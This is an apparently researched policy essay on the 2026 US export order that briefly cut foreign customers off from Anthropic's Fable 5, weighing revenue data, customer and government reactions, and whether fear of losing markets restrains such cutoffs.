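Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and its filings cover far more of its business than data from any routing service. Revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The third quarter began on the day Fable 5 returned, so a lasting loss of customers should have reduced that quarter's revenue.

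Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown to strong competing models, customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus, the data retention rule for Fable and perhaps the season. Anthropic also cut its prices, which it estimated had lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. With the same usage but no price cuts, growth would have been about 52 percent.

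Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Some of that capacity may have gone to training new models, but the spending is hard to reconcile with customers leaving Claude in large numbers, since a company in that position would not usually need to buy extra capacity in a hurry.

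A large foreign exit could still go unnoticed in total revenue. About a third of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If that share was the same in the second quarter of 2026, foreign customers would have paid about $3.9 billion and Americans $7.7 billion. If foreign revenue had then not grown at all in the third quarter, which would be a striking change in foreign demand, American revenue would have had to grow by 70 percent to produce the reported total. That is quite possible, because the company grew much faster than that in the previous quarter.

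Net revenue retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, was about 900 percent at the end of September. Some customers could still have left. If one in ten equally large customers had left and the others had each increased their spending tenfold, retention would have been 900 percent.

Signed contracts are a better guide to what customers expect. At the end of September, customers had committed to pay Anthropic $13.8 billion for services it had not yet delivered, up from $10.8 billion three months earlier, so companies signed substantial new commitments after the order. But the total grew by 28 percent, more slowly than quarterly revenue, which grew by 47 percent. Customers who feared another shutdown might increase their spending without committing as much in advance. Falling prices and frequent new models also make long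 contracts unattractive, so the slower growth in commitments is only weak evidence of that fear.

### What businesses said and prepared

Public anger shifted from the government to Anthropic within about three weeks. *Quantitative Analysis* tracked discussion on Hacker News and Reddit, two sites popular with programmers, and found that anger at the government peaked on 12 June. By 2 July, complaints about Anthropic's business practices were more common. Fable 5 had returned with a weekly usage limit, a plan to charge separately for it after 7 July, and safeguards that sent some harmless coding requests to Opus 4.8. A programmer who left over these terms was reacting to changes in the product rather than to American law, although the safeguards were a consequence of the order.

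Advice to businesses changed too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommended that companies consider export controls when they choose an AI supplier. TrueFoundry warned against depending on one model from one provider, though it sells software for managing AI models and profits when companies follow that advice. Neither statement is evidence that companies followed the advice.

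About one in eight of Vercel's business customers was running an open-weight model in production by June. Many had practical reasons unrelated to the order. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which gave it more control over its costs. Some of Vercel's customers may also run the models on American hosts, which keeps them within American jurisdiction.

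In Reuters coverage that *Quantitative Analysis* cites, the analyst Poe Zhao expected developers to send only some of their work to GLM-5.2 and keep their existing models for the rest. This could affect leverage more than the small amount of traffic suggests, because a company that has tested GLM-5.2 on a tenth of its work can move the rest much faster in an emergency.

Spellbook, a Canadian company that makes software for lawyers, gave Anthropic a clearer reason to worry about losing foreign customers. It moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report cited by Sacra. Because OpenAI is also American, the move suggests that Spellbook was concerned about competition from Anthropic rather than an order from Washington.

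The research firm Forrester expected the immediate damage to Anthropic to be limited, because Fable 5 had been available for only about 72 hours and businesses had not yet built much around it. Most customers could also return to the Claude model they had used the week before. The order is therefore a weak test of whether customers will leave American providers after a cutoff. A foreign bank would have a much stronger reason to leave if it lost access to every American model.

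### Governments

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry (2026) quotes her in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* and argues that the order intensified a desire for independence that many countries already had.

Kerry counts about 46 countries putting public money into some 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. The Center for a New American Security's broader count, described earlier, was 67 countries. Governments had started many of these projects before June, so neither number measures a response to the order. Some projects, like Canada's, rely on American cloud companies, so not every project reduces American leverage.

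Virkkunen's remark is only a statement, and the 135 projects are mostly earlier plans and spending. Kerry does not identify a budget, procurement rule or contract that a government changed because of the order. He published his account on 1 July, the day after the order ended, so he could hardly have done so. Public budgets usually take months to change, and a new data center takes years. In the first six months, a slow response would therefore be hard to distinguish from no response.

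The United States had been offering other governments another way to secure their access to AI. In February 2026, at an AI summit in India, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios offered American help to countries that wanted strategic autonomy. Under a declaration called Pax Silica, 24 governments agreed to cooperate on secure supply chains for AI. A government that joins such an arrangement may get more reliable access to chips and models, but that access remains under American control. Kerry thinks the order undermined these efforts because it treated allies as adversaries.

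He had seen a similar reaction in 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance programs, including PRISM. Foreign customers looked for European service providers and data centers, and Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, called for a European internet. The European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States and was considering a third in 2026.

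This history supports Kerry's claim that distrust can last for more than a decade, but it gives less support to the idea that distrust ends dependence. American companies still dominate the world's cloud market after years of European anger. Some European customers got data centers closer to home, but an American company often owned them. Customers could respond faster to the June order because switching AI models is easier than replacing a whole cloud system. They could also remain partly dependent on American companies, with new European data centers running American models.

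### The argument that the order increased dependence

The Economist instead argued in June 2026 that the episode had shown many countries how much they need America. In its view, foreign governments looked for a way to do without American AI and found none.

Some of the evidence fits this reading well. Foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 after Fable 5 had returned, which would have been unnecessary if a Chinese model could do the same work. Even before the order, Kerry had heard foreign diplomats ask for more American AI, complaining that Glasswing was at first open only to Americans.

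Spending also suggests that, at least in 2026, most businesses kept using American models for their most valuable work, even if the order frightened foreign customers. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter after the order, and American companies received almost all the money spent through Vercel's service.

The order gave foreigners a better idea of how dependent they already were on American models, but it did not by itself make those models more useful or the alternatives worse. In Clayton and colleagues' terms, it therefore did not increase Washington's power. The United States similarly learned how dependent it was on Chinese rare earths, and it responded by trying to develop other sources.

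An order could increase dependence in other ways. A government might accept American conditions in return for guaranteed access, then cancel its own AI project. Companies might test the alternatives during a shutdown, find them inadequate and stop paying to keep a backup ready. Or countries might rush to build data centers and fill them with Nvidia chips, which would make them less dependent on American models but more dependent on American hardware.

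The Economist's reading describes the summer of 2026 better than talk of a mass exit does. It is a weaker guide to the following years, because a government that has just learned how much it needs a foreign supplier has a stronger reason to pay for an alternative. The same government might buy more American AI this year because nothing else is good enough, and also finance a national project so that it never has to depend on a foreign supplier again. American leverage over it would be strong at first but decline later.

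### Measuring exit and dependence

Sales figures alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities, since a company that keeps a second model ready may continue to buy the first. Several measures together would distinguish between them much better.

| What to measure | If foreigners are leaving | If dependence is deepening |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign spending on all American AI services | It grows more slowly than American spending | It grows at least as fast |
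| Sales by Mistral and other suppliers outside American control | They win a larger share of foreign customers' spending | Their share falls |
| Foreign customers' contracts with American providers | Shorter, with more rights to leave | Longer, with larger commitments |
| Time a business needs to replace its American model | It falls as businesses test substitutes | It rises as they build more around one model |
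| Government money committed after 12 June | It pays for models and computing that Washington cannot close | It pays for American services or for guaranteed access to them |

The most useful single figure would be Anthropic's revenue by region for each quarter of 2026, along with the same figures from OpenAI and Google. Researchers could then compare foreign customers with American ones. Both groups lost Fable 5 and saw the same new models and price cuts, but only foreigners faced a legal ban based on nationality. The extra effect on foreign customers would be roughly

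(foreign growth after − foreign growth before) − (American growth after − American growth before).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that foreign revenue grew by 140 percent in the quarter before the order and 30 percent in the quarter after it, while American revenue grew by 145 percent and then 55 percent. Foreign growth fell by 110 percentage points and American growth by 90. The 20-point difference would be an estimate of how much the order slowed foreign sales, beyond any slowdown that affected all customers.

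The comparison would work only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Foreign companies might, for example, be quicker to switch to a Chinese model because it is cheaper. American companies also learned in June that their government could take a model away overnight, so some may have bought backups too. Subtracting their reaction would then make the effect on foreign companies look smaller than it was. A survey of both groups could reduce this problem by asking which substitute each company had tested, when, and whether an American order could cut off access to that one as well.

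## Whether the fear of losing customers restrains a cutoff

A cutoff may drive foreign customers away, but this restrains a government only if its officials expect the loss and consider it important. The best evidence of whether American officials do is what they said and did around the June 2026 order.

### Signs that officials care about foreign markets

The Trump administration made selling AI abroad a goal of its foreign policy. As Kerry recounts, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed to spread American models, hardware and standards abroad and to build "an enduring global alliance" on America's lead in AI. The Commerce Department, which later issued the June order, also runs the program that promotes these exports.

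A government that promotes AI exports has a reason not to frighten its customers, but the exports also give it more to threaten them with. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) explains that partner countries decide how to configure their systems and what rules apply, while the chips, models and cloud software underneath remain American or under American control. The export drive is therefore good evidence that officials value foreign dependence, but it gives little assurance that they would never exploit it.

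Lutnick himself once argued that a cutoff would drive customers to rivals. In April 2025 the government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the ban, warning it would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. The government relented in July and allowed sales again, and Lutnick told CNBC that the United States wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology.

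An industry source made a similar argument in June 2026, warning in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. The source had a commercial interest in saying so, but the warning appeared two weeks before the government lifted the order and could have influenced that decision. An administration official had already said that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

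Officials also tried to avoid issuing the order. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a day of efforts to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A voluntary withdrawal would have cut off the same people without advertising that American law could end their access. However, these accounts come from officials defending their decision, and none mentions foreign customers as a reason for the reluctance.

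### Why the government reversed the order

The government lifted the order after 18 days. The reasons that reporters quoted from Lutnick's letter of 30 June are about security, although the quick reversal could suggest that the government feared losing markets. *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had taken steps to address the models' risks. He also cited its promises to cooperate on future models and report misuse.

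In his public statement, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach hostile users. He added that the review would strengthen American leadership in AI, the closest he came to giving a commercial reason. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

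The timing favors the security explanation, because Sacks set the condition for lifting the order before foreign customers had had time to leave. On 13 June, the day after the order, he said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. New Kerala (2026) reported that he hoped Fable would return to general release "as soon as possible". The government lifted the order after Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak.

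The order in which users regained access fits this explanation too. The first exemptions went to American institutions, and Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting in July. A government worried about foreign markets would have had reason to readmit some large foreign customers early. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick's letter also reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement "should circumstances change". That kept pressure on Anthropic, but it also showed foreign buyers that they could lose access again.

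Commercial motives may still have played a part. Anthropic said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was "probably impossible", so the government accepted some risk when it reopened access. Export sales may have helped to justify that risk, but so may the needs of American businesses and of people defending American networks. The shutdown affected Americans and foreigners alike, so its reversal does not show how much weight officials gave to foreigners. By the end of the episode, Anthropic had also given the government expanded early access to its models.

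The safeguards and promises are the better explanation of the reversal. Concern about markets may have made officials readier to accept them.

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, mentions but does not endorse a claim that officials acted because Anthropic had shared a powerful version of its model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. If the claim is true, sharing the model with a company in an allied country helped cause the cutoff, whereas fear of losing allied customers would be expected to discourage one.

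### When restraint fails

Leaders with little time left in office have a weak reason to protect leverage that their successors will use, but investors make this less true in AI than in many other industries. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026), and by the end of June 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to sell shares. Share prices depend on sales expected years ahead, so a cutoff that made foreign sales less likely could lower them while the officials responsible were still in office.

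Restraint can also fail because an agency makes the decision and companies lose the income. BIS, the export control agency, loses nothing from its budget when Anthropic loses a customer. Congress funds BIS, and S&P Global reported that the agency was seeking to increase its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million. The June letter did not need approval from the State Department, which would have to deal with angry allies. Commerce also has its own export program, but that did not prevent the order, so making one department responsible for both promoting and controlling exports is not enough to make it weigh the two equally.

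Kerry saw the same problem from inside the government. After the Snowden leaks in 2013, he found a White House discussion "focused entirely on national security" and irritated some colleagues by raising the damage to American companies. The Obama administration eventually declassified many documents, appointed an outside review board and, in 2014, adopted new safeguards for foreigners' data. This is Kerry's account of his own role, but the sequence is believable and suggests that commercial costs can change policy after the damage has begun.

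How soon officials listen depends partly on which company complains. Huang could make Nvidia's case to Trump in person, but Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the June order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A company with little support in Washington may be unable to turn even a large commercial loss into political pressure.

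A security scare is the best-supported explanation of why the fear of losing customers did not prevent the June order. Such a scare makes the gain from a cutoff look very large and leaves officials little time to estimate the loss. The order came about a day after Jassy's warning. According to Politico reporting that IAPP cites, officials believed they had "proof" of a danger and were "unmoved" by Amodei's arguments.

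The fear of losing customers should have been at its strongest in this case, but it did not stop the government. The order covered every foreign customer, including those in the closest allied countries, because of a flaw that Anthropic could address within weeks. Officials may have expected a brief suspension to do little lasting harm, and Anthropic's later revenue is consistent with that. This is also a reason to expect the government to hesitate less next time.

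A small, poor country is a tempting target for Washington because American developers would hardly notice the lost sales. They would lose more if customers elsewhere thought the same could happen to them. A German company had little reason to fear being next when Western governments disconnected Iranian banks, since it had no nuclear program. European public bodies could more easily imagine themselves in the position of an international court's prosecutor who lost his email. Cutting off a small and apparently harmless customer may therefore drive away much more business than cutting off a small adversary.

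A government that expects to lose its lead may be tempted to use it early. The temptation is greatest while the gap is still wide and officials are convinced it will soon close, because a cutoff achieves less once substitutes are nearly as good. The gap in AI models has not followed that pattern. No official is known to have defended the June order as a last chance to use American power, and in the H20 case Lutnick drew the opposite conclusion, that selling chips would prolong the lead.

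### Why states threaten the wrong targets

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argued that governments impose sanctions most readily where sanctions achieve least. He attributed this to expectations of future conflict. A state that expects more conflict with a target wants it weakened, even if the target concedes nothing. The target is reluctant to concede because it expects the other side to use any concession against it later, and because yielding once may invite more demands.

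Allies worry less that conceding on one issue will strengthen a future enemy, so a serious threat can win large concessions from them. But a state has less desire to hurt its allies, and it can usually settle disputes with them without threats.

Drezner's study of the Korean peninsula illustrates both halves of the argument. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for nuclear weapons. The United States threatened to withhold help with civilian nuclear power and cast doubt on the wider alliance, and South Korea canceled the purchase in 1976. North Korea resisted threats of sanctions in the early 1990s, then agreed in 1994 to freeze its nuclear program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

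A simplified version of the reasoning shows where the fear of losing customers comes in. Let c be the cost of a cutoff to the state that orders it, and C the cost to the target. Let k, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the other side's loss that each side counts as its own gain. It is higher when they expect more conflict. The state benefits from carrying out a cutoff, even without a concession, if

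kC > c.

A concession of size D costs the target D now and, in its own estimation, another kD because its opponent has gained. Refusing costs it C, less kc for the harm that the opponent suffers. The most that it will concede is therefore

D = (C − kc) / (1 + k).

In an invented example where C = 100, raising the state's own cost from 5 to 20 affects an ally and an adversary very differently.

| Target | Cost to the state ordering the cutoff | Would it carry out the threat? | Most that the target would concede |
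|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, k = 0.1 | 5 | Yes | 90 |
| Ally, k = 0.1 | 20 | No | Nothing, because it can ignore the threat |
| Adversary, k = 0.8 | 5 | Yes | 53 |
| Adversary, k = 0.8 | 20 | Yes | 47 |

Lost customers are part of c, the state's cost of imposing a cutoff. Fear of losing them can therefore protect an ally from a cutoff but do almost nothing to protect an adversary. If the adversary has good substitutes and its own cost, C, is only 10, the state will still impose the cutoff when c is 5, but the adversary will concede no more than about 3.

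China is close to that last case for AI services. Anthropic already refuses to serve it, and Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models, so the United States would lose few customers and win few concessions with a stricter ban. A chip cutoff would hurt China more, but China would still be reluctant to yield because it expects conflict.

Threats would probably win more concessions from allies, especially those that need models like Mythos 5 to protect their banks and power grids. A private warning might be enough, and the public would never hear of it. The lack of known threats to allies over AI is therefore poor evidence that Washington has made none.

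The June order demanded nothing of any foreign government, but it may have led allies to expect more conflict, which would make them less willing to concede to later demands. If an ally's k rose from 0.1 to 0.3 as a result, the most it would concede at a cost of 5 to Washington would fall from 90 to 76.

### Retaliation is a different restraint

Lutnick also said that the return of the H20 to China in 2025 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. China had restricted exports of these magnets earlier that year, and a shortage had briefly closed a Ford factory in Chicago. The US government may have wanted to keep Chinese customers, but it also wanted the magnets, so the case that looks most like fear of erosion also involved retaliation.

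Retaliation worries even officials who care little about the long term. Customers may take years to leave, but a missing component can stop a factory within weeks, and the president hears from its workers and owners immediately. A country also does not need to be a good customer to retaliate. China could restrain Washington through its control over minerals even if it bought no American AI.

BIS's record after 2025 fits this explanation. On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce. China suspended its newest rare-earth controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that had extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms. By July 2026, BIS had added nobody to the blacklist since October, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global. It had also not acted on a letter from four committee chairmen asking it to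 address risks in chipmaking equipment and undersea cables. Kessler did not attribute any of this to China, and BIS may have had other reasons. Still, after holding back for months on companies that hostile states might use, BIS closed a model to every ally overnight.

When he learned of the order, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "just baffling" that an administration in favor of exporting advanced AI chips to China also wanted to keep Britain from using America's best models. His comments appear in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. Britain holds nothing comparable to China's minerals, so fear of retaliation would explain some of the difference. It cannot explain all of it, because chip sales also earn money for Nvidia and nobody designed the June order as a policy toward Britain.

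Some allies could retaliate. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and the Gulf states can offer or withhold capital and energy. Their threats are less believable than China's because these allies depend on American protection or American technology. ASML, for instance, gets the light source for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. Chicago Policy Review adds that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure the United States faces to reproduce that supply at home. Retaliation would increase that pressure, so the ally would risk losing its own chokepoint.

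A country like Canada has some protection against a cutoff because American developers want its customers and American industry needs its energy and minerals. A country that buys little American AI and controls no important supply has neither form of protection.

### The Chokepoint Trap

If retaliation protects a country, every government has a reason to acquire its own chokepoint. Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan examine the consequences in *The Chokepoint Trap*, which *Foreign Affairs* published in autumn 2026. According to the subtitle on Farrell's website, the search for economic security will end in "geopolitical calamity".

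The three write that a decade earlier, most governments saw mainly the efficiency of global supply chains, but that they now hold what the essay calls the chokepoint view. In this view, a great power tries to control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its adversaries. Farrell finds this view in Washington under both Biden and Trump, and in Beijing under Xi. He thinks the Biden administration often meant to use chokepoints for good, but had trouble seeing that other countries might not accept its right to do so.

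The essay mainly criticizes officials for neglecting strategy. They ask what leverage they have and what leverage others have over them, but not what will happen when many countries build up such power at once. The result is a security dilemma, a term from the study of arms races. One state's efforts to protect itself alarm others, which respond in kind and leave everyone less safe. *The Economic Security Dilemma*, by Christie and Wigell, likewise applies the ideas of deterrence and arms races to economic policy, and argues that economic measures lie on a continuum with war and peace.

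The United States, for example, already keeps ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China. In October 2026 Congress was advancing the MATCH Act, a bill to stop ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling China less advanced machines as well. China could respond by withholding rare earths. Europeans also worry about their own position. In one scenario by European researchers, the Pentagon decides that losing control over ASML's machines would be as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons, and Washington tries to impose joint control over the company.

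The fear of losing customers may not restrain governments. A government that sees its hold weakening may tighten it, as the MATCH Act would, instead of using it more sparingly. One country's restraint may also go unrewarded. If the United States stopped threatening cutoffs, China would still have reason to keep its hold on minerals, because a later president could resume the threats. A cutoff also risks retaliation, as well as lost customers, if users respond by acquiring chokepoints of their own.

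The security dilemma is more dangerous for chips and minerals than for access to AI models, so chips and minerals fit the comparison with an arms race better. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose work Farrell draws on, argued that a security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A country that downloads an open-weight model becomes safer without gaining any power to harm the United States, whereas a ban on exporting minerals or chipmaking equipment protects one side by threatening the other.

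Mutual vulnerability can also produce restraint, as it did in the October 2025 truce between the United States and China. But the truce suspended only some controls, for a year, and both countries kept their chokepoints, so each still had a reason to prepare for the truce to end.

### Ways to make restraint credible

Foreign customers who cannot rely on officials to be cautious might rely on a law that limits when officials can cut off access to a model. Congress could require a published technical finding, the agreement of several departments and advance notice to allied customers, and could make any cutoff expire automatically after 30 days. Anthropic accepted in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign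 Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

Such a law would make some cutoffs harder. The June order might have failed a requirement to publish reasons, since Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times. But Congress would almost certainly allow an exception for emergencies, and officials regarded the situation in June as an emergency. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, and the 2018 export control act exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary law on judicial review. Even a successful lawsuit could take longer than the 18 days the order lasted. A later administration could also turn to a different law, as officials did in June when they used a law about exports to take a model off the domestic market.

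Chicago Policy Review proposes an access framework for allies. It would specify what determines the level of capability each ally receives, when Washington may restrict access, and how each ally is protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit their transfer. The aim is to reserve revocation for emergencies so that it does not become a routine means of pressure.

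The exchange of obligations gives Washington a reason to keep its word, because it would lose the allies' cooperation if it didn't. However, the framework would also sort allies into levels, and the power to promote or demote an ally would give Washington new leverage over it. The promise also may not survive a change of government. The Trump administration, for example, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's privileges for close allies within months of taking office. A treaty would be firmer, but presidents can leave treaties too, as Trump did in 2019 when he took the United States out of a nuclear arms treaty with Russia without a vote in Congress.

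Contracts offer weaker protection. A bank could ask its AI provider for months of notice, help with moving to another model and compensation if access ended. These terms would not bind the US government, and a provider would break them rather than risk the penalties for disobeying an order. Compensation would still help the bank, and a provider that owed large sums to foreign customers would lobby harder against a cutoff. But the provider would have to charge for the risk, and might be unable to pay if the government cut off many customers at once.

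Local hosting goes further because it changes who physically controls the model. If an American developer placed a copy of its model in a German data center run by a German company, and kept no way to disable it remotely, the copy could keep working after Washington ordered a cutoff.

American law could still apply to the model abroad. The June controls covered "in-country transfer", which in export law includes passing an item to a new user within the same foreign country. Under a similar order, the German host might need an American license to let another German company use its copy. Complying would leave its customers no safer from a cutoff than before, while refusing would put the host at risk of losing access to American chips, updates and banks.

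A later US government would have the least power over a copy of a model that a foreign customer owned outright and could run without further American help. For the same reason, the US government is least likely to allow such copies of the strongest American models. Developers fear theft of the weights, and officials would have to give up control before they knew who might misuse them. Froman describes this as a trade-off between bringing allies into the American technology system and the risk of sharing some of its most powerful technology.
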